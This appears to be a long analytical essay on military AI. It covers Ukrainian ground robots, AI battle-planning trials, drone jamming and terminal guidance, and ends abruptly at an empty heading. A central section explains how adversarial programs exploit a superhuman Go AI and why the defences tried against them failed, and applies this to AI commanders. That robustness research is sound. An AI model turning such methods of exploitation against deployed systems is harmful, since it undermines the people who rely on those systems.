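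The Russian position had withstood two assaults by other Ukrainian units. This time drones bombed it, and a small robot carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives drove up and exploded. As another robot approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Two soldiers came out, and drones escorted them to the Ukrainian lines. Ukrainian infantry, who had been waiting five kilometres away, then entered the position without firing a shot, according to Realitatea, a Romanian news site that relays reporting by Politico.

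The attack shows the value of expendable machines, since infantry had already failed there and lost men. The robots could attack without fear, but the surrender depended equally on the Russians being afraid. Robots defending the trench could not have been frightened into surrendering. Ukraine also chose to publicise this attack while trying to sell its robots abroad, so it is unlikely to be typical.

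A later attack depended less on the defenders surrendering. In February 2026 Russian soldiers were using a thick-walled school in Kupiansk as a base, with nets over the windows to keep drones out. Ukrainian operators drove several robots there at night in a snowstorm. One fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows, and two others exploded in or beside the building, which collapsed. The Ukrainian commander told Deccan Herald that at least nine Russians were inside.

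Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of these missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded, and Ukrainian soldiers had carried out only dozens of robot assaults. Deccan Herald attributes more than 9,000 missions in March to armed robots, but that number matches the ministry's total for missions of every kind. The figures are good evidence that robots can spare soldiers some dangerous journeys, but they provide little evidence about whether robots can win battles.

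A much larger assault apparently failed in late October. According to the Russian account reported in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), 28 ground robots attacked Russian positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were packed with explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with drones. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and Defence24 treats both the number of robots and the outcome as unconfirmed.

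If the Russian account is right, the robots' lack of fear made little difference. Ground robots are slower and easier to see than small flying drones, and the Russians could attack them from a distance with machines that also felt no fear. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks the next 28 robots might get through, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands. He puts the price of some models at a few tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, all 28 would have cost $840,000, and they could have been destroyed without killing any Ukrainians. That supports the premise that a country can accept heavy losses in a machine force, at least while it can afford to replace the robots.

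Ground robots have also contributed to larger successes. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used them in an operation that, according to its commander, had recovered 277 square kilometres by mid-October. The operation also used aerial drones and electronic warfare, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the robots.

People steered the machines in almost all of these attacks. At Kupiansk the drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a similar operation near Dobropillya, where operators used three flying drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers. Noone adds that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross Ukraine's churned-up ground by themselves.

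Human officers chose the targets, timed the assaults and decided whether to continue, so the attacks are evidence about machines that feel no fear, not about machine command. A Ukrainian officer told Deccan Herald that "everything always comes down to how well the commander, staff and operators are trained."

### What fear is good for

Fear makes soldiers fire less, but it also keeps them alive. A frightened soldier who stays behind a wall may shoot a third as often and be three times as hard to hit. In Lanchester's equation both *a* and *b* then fall to a third, and 1,000 soldiers are again evenly matched with 1,000 robots. The figure of 1.7 applies only if fear reduces the soldiers' fire without making them harder to hit.

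Robots could also take cover without feeling fear, but somebody would have to program them to recognise danger and decide how much risk a task justifies. An operator can make that decision instead, though Defence24 points out that a ground robot's camera is so low that the operator often needs a drone overhead to understand what is happening.

Commanders can also learn from their soldiers' fear that a plan isn't working. In spring 1917, after a costly offensive had failed, soldiers in many French divisions refused to attack again, although most were still willing to defend their trenches. The army's new commander, Philippe Pétain, improved their conditions and put off further large offensives. The French army recovered and was on the winning side the following year. Robots would have continued the attacks for as long as anyone ordered them to. A general who commands machines can see how many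 have been lost, but no mutiny will force the general to stop.

Refusal can protect civilians as well as hinder coups, because soldiers may not fire on a crowd when ordered to.

Fear does not always make human units fall apart. *Michael Taylor on John Keegan's The Face of Battle* (Taylor, 2023) describes Marshall's view that soldiers keep fighting mainly because of their ties to the four or five people beside them. Taylor acknowledges that Marshall is a doubtful authority, but many units have fought on after terrible losses. In September 1944 about 740 British soldiers held the northern end of the bridge at Arnhem for more than three days against German tanks, and no relief reached them.

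This kind of cohesion makes the 30 per cent breaking point in the example above very uncertain. Some units give up after light losses, and others fight until almost everyone is dead, wounded or out of ammunition. Robots would be more predictable, which would help their own commanders plan but might also help the enemy.

### Stopping a force that can't panic

An army facing people can often win without killing most of them. *Brains & Bullets* (Pack, 2017) reviews a book by Leo Murray, which argues that attackers should give their opponents a chance to run or surrender, for example by pausing an artillery bombardment, rather than simply try to overpower them. Offering that chance is useless against robots. If 100 soldiers would give up after 30 casualties, an attacker facing 100 robots in the same trenches might have to destroy all of them, more than three times as many.

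But most ground robots in Ukraine last only about 24 hours before the battery runs out or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. Even after a successful robot assault, soldiers have to come forward to hold the ground or at least to change the batteries. An enemy who blocks the road for a day may therefore disable a position that would take much longer to destroy robot by robot. Surrounded soldiers can hold out for weeks by rationing their food. Robots can save power by not moving, but they still need some to watch for the enemy and fire.

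An enemy could also cut the operators' links to the robots or attack the operators themselves. The soldiers supporting a robot force can still panic, and driving them off would leave the robots without repairs, ammunition or anyone to occupy captured ground.

Commanders may want to give machines a breaking point. A force that never retreats can lose everything in a hopeless attack, so its designers might program the robots to withdraw after losing 30 per cent of their number. An enemy would then have to destroy only 30 robots in 100 to win the position, the same as with the soldiers. The surviving 70 would at least leave in good order, with their weapons, and could fight again the next day. But an enemy who worked out the rule would know exactly how many robots to destroy.

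## How well machines command against opponents who adapt

An enemy might discover an AI commander's habits, such as a rule about when to withdraw, and learn to exploit them. In most experiments with AI planners, nobody was looking for such weaknesses. The best evidence of what happens when somebody looks for them comes from the board game Go.

### Planning trials in Las Vegas

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run the best-known planning experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each 2025 experiment covered one step in planning a battle. Software teams built tools for that step, and the experiment compared the tools' results with the work of military staff.

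DASH-2, an Air Force experiment in summer 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do the job unaided, then had two weeks to write software to help them. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

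Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster, but that figure includes the bad plans. The mistakes were subtle. Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

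Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which sounds more favourable than Claude's account. Both can be right, because the staff's plans may have had just as many faults. Even if only half of the ten machine plans worked, the commander would have five good ones in eight seconds, but somebody would still have to identify them. Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. Checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take an officer 100 hours, which is the kind of overload Hill and Gerras predicted.

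DASH-3, held that September with American, Canadian and British staff, required fuller courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might include the route, refuelling, jamming and cyber support. As noted earlier, 97 per cent of the AI's plans and 48 per cent of the staff's counted as viable in this trial. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, while the software could produce plans in under a minute.

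The 97 per cent is the score of the best of seven teams' systems, so luck might explain some of it. If all seven systems were no better than the staff and each produced 30 plans, the luckiest would be expected to score about 60 per cent. Since 97 is far higher, the best system probably did outperform these particular staff, but its score is little evidence of how good the other six were.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* how the conditions affected the result. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff and the AI systems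 received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, which the staff often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best system had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the text so its software could use both.

Some of this advantage would carry over to war, where tired people also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. An army could also prepare data on its own missiles in advance. But it would normally give an electronic warfare problem to someone who knew the field, and it couldn't tidy up reports about an enemy who was trying to confuse it.

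DASH-3 also gave little evidence of whether developers had fixed the sort of mistake Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. One participant called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions". Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

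In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of those steps, so that software identified what could be done about a target, matched weapons to it and produced courses of action. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had spent that week adjusting their tools in response to users' comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions, but that analysts were still working on the data.

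None of these results comes from a contest with an enemy who studied the software's plans and changed tactics to beat them. The latest DASH came a little closer. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (September 2026) that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and that Ohlund said the exercise had focused on game theory and on problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no performance figures.

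### A Chinese staff officer made of software

Chinese researchers have tested software against more experienced officers. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a system from the National University of Defence Technology that helps a battalion commander by picking out important reports and pointing out what the commander doesn't yet know. A team led by Bo Huang compared the system with five military experts in a simulated beach landing, and published the research in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026. The experts had served for an average of 12 years and had research experience in amphibious warfare.

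Press accounts credit the software with a 43 per cent gain in speed but disagree about what it was compared with. CW Pakistan says that the command team acted 43 per cent faster than before, while The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says that the software decided 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. The first would show that the software helps a human staff work faster, and the second that it can decide faster than people do. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber describes a 43 per cent shorter decision cycle, which would cut a ten-minute cycle to just under six minutes. That is a much smaller gain than the Air Force reported, perhaps because the Chinese measured a whole cycle of command and the Americans a single step.

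The system also reportedly recalled vital information with more than 90 per cent accuracy under heavy jamming, but good recall can't recover reports that the jamming blocked. If half the reports from the beach never arrive, software that retains 90 per cent of the rest has only 45 per cent of what the troops sent. Good recall is still useful in a confused battle, when officers may forget an early report that later turns out to matter.

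According to DonanımHaber, the researchers had trained the system only for landings and had not fully tested it in cities or mountains. It also relies on a record of its commander's past decisions, so it has no data to use when the commander is new. An enemy who had studied the same commander might be able to predict its advice.

The Defense Post took its figures from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that in January 2024 the newspaper completely misrepresented another paper from the same journal, reporting a link between a military AI and a commercial model when no such experiment had taken place. The landing story may still be accurate, but this is a reason to treat the 43 per cent figure as provisional.

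China may gain more from such a system than an army with recent experience of war would, because few Chinese officers have seen combat. War on the Rocks notes that the two men China put under investigation in January 2026 were the last at the top of its military with substantial operational experience. But comparing the software with officers who have mostly studied landings gives weaker evidence of how it would do against people who have carried one out.

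### Why a good plan can lose

A planner facing a fixed problem can look for the plan that works best on average. That plan may work badly against an enemy who is learning, because the enemy can work it out too.

Suppose an AI commander has enough troops to defend only one of two roads, north or south, and stops the attack only if it defends the road the enemy takes. In the records used to train it, enemies took the north road 80 per cent of the time. The AI could defend the north every time, defend it 80 per cent of the time, or choose by tossing a coin.

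| Defender's rule | Attacks stopped if the enemy behaves as in the records | Attacks stopped once the enemy knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend the north | 80% | 0% |
| Defend the north four times in five | 68% | 20% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

The first rule would rank highest in a trial based on past battles, although it loses every time to an enemy who has worked it out. The coin would look mediocre in the same trial, but no enemy can push its win rate below 50 per cent. In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the difference between the best win rate any strategy could guarantee and the rate this strategy gets against the opponent best suited to beat it. The first rule's exploitability is 50 percentage points, the second's is 30 and the coin's is zero.

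A high rating in DASH-3 therefore doesn't rule out high exploitability. Every plan that defends the north might be viable and tactically valid, but a commander who defended the north every day would soon lose to an opponent who adapted.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In air combat, software faces an opponent who reacts. The software's 5–0 simulated win over a fighter pilot, mentioned earlier, came in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. The pilot changed his tactics for the last fight and survived longer, but five short fights gave him little chance to find a weakness in the software.

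DARPA later moved the research into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 it announced that AI had flown the aircraft in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but DARPA did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let AI fly a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot aboard, in simulated long-range combat, including against a real Gripen.

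These flights showed that software trained in a simulator could safely fly a real fighter close to another, which AlphaDogfight had left in doubt. They provide much less evidence about whether pilots could learn to beat the software, since testing that would take many fights against the same software. Pilots must also be willing to use it. The War Zone mentions an earlier DARPA test of AI cockpit assistants in which a pilot switched his off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

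### How a poor player beats a superhuman one

Researchers have looked for weaknesses much more thoroughly in programs that play Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, plays far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker began with random moves and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

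The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo let the attacker capture the whole ring, which usually decided the game. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though it trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. More thinking time helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten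 million positions before each move.

The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo, which beat the best professionals. Human experts also learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. If AI commanders have similar weaknesses, an army with mediocre generals could defeat a much better AI commander by finding one situation that it misjudges.

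### Attempts to repair the weakness

Engineers who know about a trick can train their program against it. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that newly trained attackers could beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest remedy, starting some of its practice games from positions containing the ring. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 92 per cent of games with a slightly altered version of the trick. They also found an unrelated weakness that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, which allowed the attacker to rescue a group that had seemed lost.

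For the second remedy, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defence. It won 81 per cent of games against the final version when KataGo looked ahead a moderate amount, which was still enough for superhuman play.

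The last attempted fix was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the design was causing the weakness, but the new program also lost to the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from how these programs learn. They become strong by playing against themselves, and a copy with the same blind spot never exploits it. AI commanders could have the same problem, because developers who want to train them on millions of simulated battles would probably have them fight copies of themselves. Training against varied opponents should help, but nine rounds of it were not enough in Go.

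The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. A version from May 2024, examining about 65,000 positions a move, lost 56 per cent of its games to the best new attacker. But a government could still easily afford to train an attacker. In games with less lookahead, the fresh attacker was winning more than 60 per cent of the time against the nine-round defence after training equivalent to running 500 graphics chips for a day.

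Finding weaknesses may also come to take less effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations in which a program makes mistakes. It is faster than the method used against KataGo because it doesn't need to train an attacker first, and it works on many kinds of program. Defenders can also use it to find mistakes before an enemy does. But the Go results suggest that finding a mistake is easier than fixing all the similar ones.

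Learning to beat an AI commander in war would be harder in some ways than learning to beat KataGo at Go. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they liked, and their simulation of Go was perfect. An enemy without a copy of the AI commander would have to learn from real battles, losing people and equipment in each one. Even with a copy, the enemy would need a good simulation of war, because a trick learned in a poor one might not work in battle. The side using the AI could also change its software before the enemy had learned to beat it.

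Yet armies won't always be able to keep their software secret. The enemy might steal it or recover it from a captured machine, and an army that adapts a freely available model, as CSIS says Russia does, starts with software its enemy can also download. War also offers many more ways to surprise an opponent than Go, where a player can only place a stone or pass. And the attack worked even though KataGo was much further above human level than any military planning software has so far been shown to be.

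Large language models, unlike Go programs such as KataGo, can follow a warning written in plain words. A commander built on one might avoid the ring as soon as somebody explained it. Researchers would have to test whether it would also recognise a ring of a slightly different shape.

### Marines against an AI that adapts

The US Marine Corps has begun a public contest, the "Mindgame" tournament, in which people will face the same AI commander many times. It was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it is too early for results. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* reports that players fight one battle between carrier strike groups and another involving drone swarms, in an online version of the commercial wargame *Command*. Service members, defence civilians and contractors, and people from allied forces could apply.

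Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, quotes the Marine Corps as telling players that their opponent "is not a scripted computer opponent". Strategy Robot, a company founded by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, built the AI to anticipate what players will do and change its strategy during the game.

Sandholm's earlier work is the best reason to expect this AI to be harder to exploit than KataGo. In 2017 his poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals compared notes on its weaknesses in the evenings, but each night the program computed better replies to the kinds of bet they had been using. Libratus was also designed to find a strategy that nobody could exploit, like the coin toss in the example of the two roads. But its version of poker has only two players and fixed rules, and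 such a strategy is much harder to calculate for a naval battle.

The tournament's scoring will make it difficult to say which side is better. Each player must complete at least five games in each scenario, and only the five best scores in each count. If a win were worth one point and a loss nothing, a player who won five games and lost 45 in a scenario would have a perfect score for it. Players also get a language model that helps them review their games, so the tournament doesn't compare AI with people working alone.

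The full record of games would be more informative than the scoreboard. If players lose their first few games and then start winning, they have probably found something to exploit, and if several players find the same trick, the AI has a weakness that an enemy could find too. If players' results don't improve over dozens of games, that would be good evidence that the AI can withstand people trying to beat it, at least in two scenarios. It would not show what happens when somebody trains another program to attack the AI, as Wang and colleagues did.

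### How people are exploited

People can also fall for the same trick repeatedly. In 218 BC Hannibal provoked a Roman army into crossing the icy river Trebia, where he had hidden troops to attack it from behind. The next year he ambushed another army in the narrow space between the hills and Lake Trasimene. The Romans then gave command to Fabius Maximus, who refused to fight Hannibal in open battle, but they grew impatient and sent a huge army to Cannae, where Hannibal drew in its centre and surrounded it. The Romans returned to Fabius's approach for good only after that defeat.

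Hannibal's tactics resembled the ring attack in Go, because a defence against one version didn't protect the Romans from the next. But he could not practise against a copy of a Roman consul. An enemy who wants to exploit a human commander has to rely on past battles, spies and guesswork, and start again when somebody else takes over. An enemy with a copy of a software commander can play millions of practice games against it, and any weakness they reveal lasts until engineers repair it.

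People may also be quicker to apply a lesson to a new case. Tseng and colleagues note that human players can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, and that the variants that beat the retrained programs differ little in difficulty for a person. But a whole government can learn far more slowly than a Go student, as the Romans did, particularly when the lesson is politically unpopular.

Other human weaknesses are common to almost everyone, and no engineer can remove them. An enemy can know that any colonel will decide badly after three nights without sleep. Commanders also tend to believe reports that fit what they already expect. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy.

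People and software are therefore exploitable in different ways, and no one has a good measurement of which is easier to exploit. One standard Tseng and colleagues use is that a program should not make losing mistakes that a person would avoid. This is sensible for deciding whether to trust a program, but it can't show which is easier to exploit, because it leaves out the mistakes that people make and the program avoids.

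### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would measure how much effort it takes to beat each kind of commander. Officers, software and mixed teams would fight the same battles against opponents whose only job was to find each commander's weaknesses. The opponents would play the same commander repeatedly and study records of its earlier games. Researchers could then count how many games the opponents needed before they were winning half the time.

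Some of the opponents should also get a copy of the software, because an enemy in war could copy software but not an officer. Running the test with and without the copy would show how much an army would lose if the enemy stole its software. The defenders should also be able to learn, with officers discussing what went wrong and engineers retraining the software. The researchers would record how long the officers and the software each took to recover, and whether the fixes worked against a slightly different attack.

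The officers would need to normally work together and to have trained for at least some of the scenarios. Other scenarios should be new to both sides. Halfway through, the organisers might change the rules of engagement, jam some of the links or feed in false reports. They would have to publish the results for every system, not just the best one.

Tests of machine command should measure who wins the battle rather than how judges rate the plan. That requires a believable way to decide what happens when forces meet. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how hard this was in Global 21, the largest game the US Naval War College has ever held. More than 700 people took part over nine days of 20 hours each. Detailed simulations helped decide which ships each side could find and track, but they fitted badly with the usual turn-based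 play.

Playing in turns would also distort a comparison with AI, because software that decides in eight seconds has no advantage over officers who take 16 minutes if both have to wait for the next turn. A continuous game in which ships and troops move unrealistically fast would exaggerate the software's advantage. The game should therefore run continuously, with units taking as long to move, refuel and reload as they would in reality.

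Researchers would also need nearly 400 games with each kind of commander to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between winning 60 per cent of battles and winning 50 per cent. They won't repeat a 700-person exercise that often, but online contests like Mindgame could supply enough games. A few large exercises could then check whether the weaknesses that players find online also lead to defeat when full staffs are in command.

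## What jamming and lost links have done to drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what happens to drones when an enemy keeps attacking their links. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, describes this in detail, drawing on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and Australian officials and analysts. The Ukrainians know the front first-hand, but some of them make the equipment they describe, and the figures they give are estimates, not measurements.

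### From analogue radio to frequency hopping

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show live video from its camera. Early models sent the video by analogue radio, so an enemy soldier with a portable receiver could watch the same picture as the pilot and see which target the drone was heading for. Jamming was also fairly simple in 2023, because most control links used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz.

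Pilots responded by moving to other frequencies. By 2025 their links ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover that range along the whole front. One of Molloy's interviewees said a new frequency may work for only a couple of days before the enemy notices and blocks it.

A jammer that blocks the whole frequency range has to spread its power thinly. If it spreads 100 watts across 900 megahertz, only about one watt falls within a drone's 10-megahertz channel. A jammer that first finds the channel and then puts all 100 watts into it is 90 times as strong there and, in open air, can reach more than nine times as far. Some Ukrainian manufacturers now build jammers that work this way, which also makes their batteries last longer.

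Digital links can hop between frequencies automatically, which makes the channel harder for an enemy to find. Suppose a link hops at random among 100 channels and a jammer blocks 20 of them. A command sent once has a one in five chance of being lost, but if the transmitter sends it three times, the chance that at least one copy arrives is more than 99 per cent. Hopping also makes it much harder for an enemy to watch the drone's video.

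The enemy can still block more channels by using more power. Molloy reports that a 20-watt jamming module could be effective in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using. Powerful jammers need large batteries and disrupt their own army's drones. They also reveal their position, and Ukrainian crews often send one drone to destroy the jammer before the others follow.

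Even with frequency hopping, the pilot's main disadvantage is distance. Suppose a drone is 9.5 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a tank carrying a jammer. The pilot is 19 times as far from the drone as the jammer is, so at the same transmitting power, the jammer's signal is about 360 times as strong when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Drones are therefore most likely to lose contact in the last seconds of flight, when the pilot most needs to steer.

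### Cables and relays

A fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem and leaves the pilot in control. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian forces had their own about a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that their company had built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and flights of 40 to 50 kilometres have since been reported.

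The cable gives off no radio signal that an enemy could jam or detect. It also lets pilots fly drones down stairs into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. A drone can land beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass.

But the spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable can catch on trees. In Russia's Kursk region, drones had to fly slowly through the vegetation, and Ukrainian soldiers shot some down with shotguns. Old cables now cover parts of the battlefield, where they tangle with new ones and wrap around vehicles' wheels. Another drone can cut a cable by flying through it. Each drone also still needs a pilot, whom the enemy can kill.

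Relays help when the pilot's signal can't reach far enough. A drone hovering high up can repeat the signal to another drone behind a hill. In a mesh network, many drones or ground stations relay one another's messages, so a message can take a different route if one of them fails. But the links still use radio, so enough jamming can split the network into groups that can't reach each other. Every relay is also another transmitter for the enemy to find.

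Armies also use civilian networks to control drones. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Pilots controlled them through Russia's own mobile phone network, and autopilot software kept them steady when commands arrived late. According to Molloy, the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. The pilots needed no transmitters of their own near the bases, but the attack would have failed if Russia had switched off the network in time.

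Ukraine has made some links between pilots and drones longer. In March 2026, remotely operated interceptor drones destroyed Russian Shahed attack drones during a large raid. The following month, the defence minister said Ukraine was expanding the system so that pilots could work hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. This keeps the pilots safe but makes air defence more dependent on communications. Armies facing jamming may therefore still prefer remote pilots to autonomy where they can protect the link.

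### Letting the drone finish the attack

Terminal guidance, like that on the Lupynis, overcomes jamming in the last stretch of flight by tracking the chosen target from one video frame to the next. A simpler version uses motion sensors to keep the drone flying towards the selected point even if the video fails, but the drone misses if the target moves.

According to Molloy, AI has raised the distance at which drones can recognise targets from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. That sounds optimistic for the cheapest drones, whose cameras had trouble at 500 metres in 2025.

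A drone with terminal guidance still has to get near its target before it can use that guidance. Ukraine's long-range drones can get there without satellite navigation by matching the ground below to stored images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a quadcopter, the Ghost Dragon, that does this with just a downward-facing camera and a one-gigahertz processor.

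Cameras work poorly in bad weather. In November 2025, several days of fog near Pokrovsk let a column of Russian vehicles attack without the losses that Ukrainian drones would normally have caused. Fog hinders software that steers by camera just as much as it hinders a human pilot. The software can also lock onto the wrong object, and an enemy can try to cause this.

Sources disagree about how well established terminal guidance is. The military news site Trench Art says Ukraine adopted it widely for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. Molloy calls drones with AI terminal guidance "immature and unreliable at scale", although elsewhere the same study reports very high hit rates for them. A technology can be both widespread and unreliable, particularly when many companies make different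 versions of it. But both armies are still buying so much fibre-optic cable that the jamming problem can't be largely solved.

Most of these systems also leave the choice of target to a person. According to Stepanenko, Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had started mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that can strike by itself only once its operators have chosen the target.

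### How often guided drones hit

The best-known estimate comes from Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme. In 2024 he said that FPV drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, or as little as 10 per cent with novice pilots, and that AI could raise this to about 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure described what the technology might achieve, but later accounts often repeat it as a measured result.

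Molloy's study contains three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Lower hit rate | Higher hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk's estimate, without and with AI | 30–50% | about 80% |
| Without and with autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| FPV drones early in the war and in 2024 | about 30% | about 70% |

None of these comparisons includes a count of drones launched and targets hit. The last one also covers a period in which pilots gained experience and radios improved, so the whole rise can't be attributed to AI.

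The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, and jamming, weather or mechanical faults stop 40 before they can lock on. Even if the software then never missed, only 60 per cent of the drones launched would hit. For a hit rate of 80 per cent across all drones launched, at least 80 in 100 would have to get close enough to lock on. A rate of 80 per cent among drones that had already locked on would be much easier to achieve, but it would leave out those lost on the way.

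A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said he couldn't have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. He was in a good position to judge that flight, but individual reports like his don't establish how much AI guidance helps overall, because successful attacks are more likely to be reported than failures.

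Ukraine already collects some of the data for a better answer. Units earn points towards new equipment by submitting video of their strikes, which gives the government a large record of hits. To calculate a hit rate, it would also need to count the drones that missed or never arrived. It could then compare the hit rates of guided and unguided drones launched by units of similar skill in the same sector and month.

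Terminal guidance could justify its cost even if it delivered only a third of the 40-point gain that its supporters expect. An FPV drone can cost about $500, and Molloy puts the price of a simple targeting system at about $150, so guidance raises the price by about 30 per cent. If unguided drones hit 40 per cent of the time, guided ones give more hits for the money if they hit more than 52 per cent of the time.

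### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications. It is hard to jam over a wide area, but many units depend on the same company and network. On 24 July 2025 an internal software failure shut down the service worldwide for about two and a half hours.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink had failed along the entire front. By his account, units kept fighting but had to carry out missions without their usual video feeds and use attack drones for reconnaissance. He called for a wider range of communications. The outage was too short to show whether Ukrainian units could have fought well for days without Starlink, but it showed that one fault could affect all of them at once without any enemy action.

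### How Russia lost Starlink

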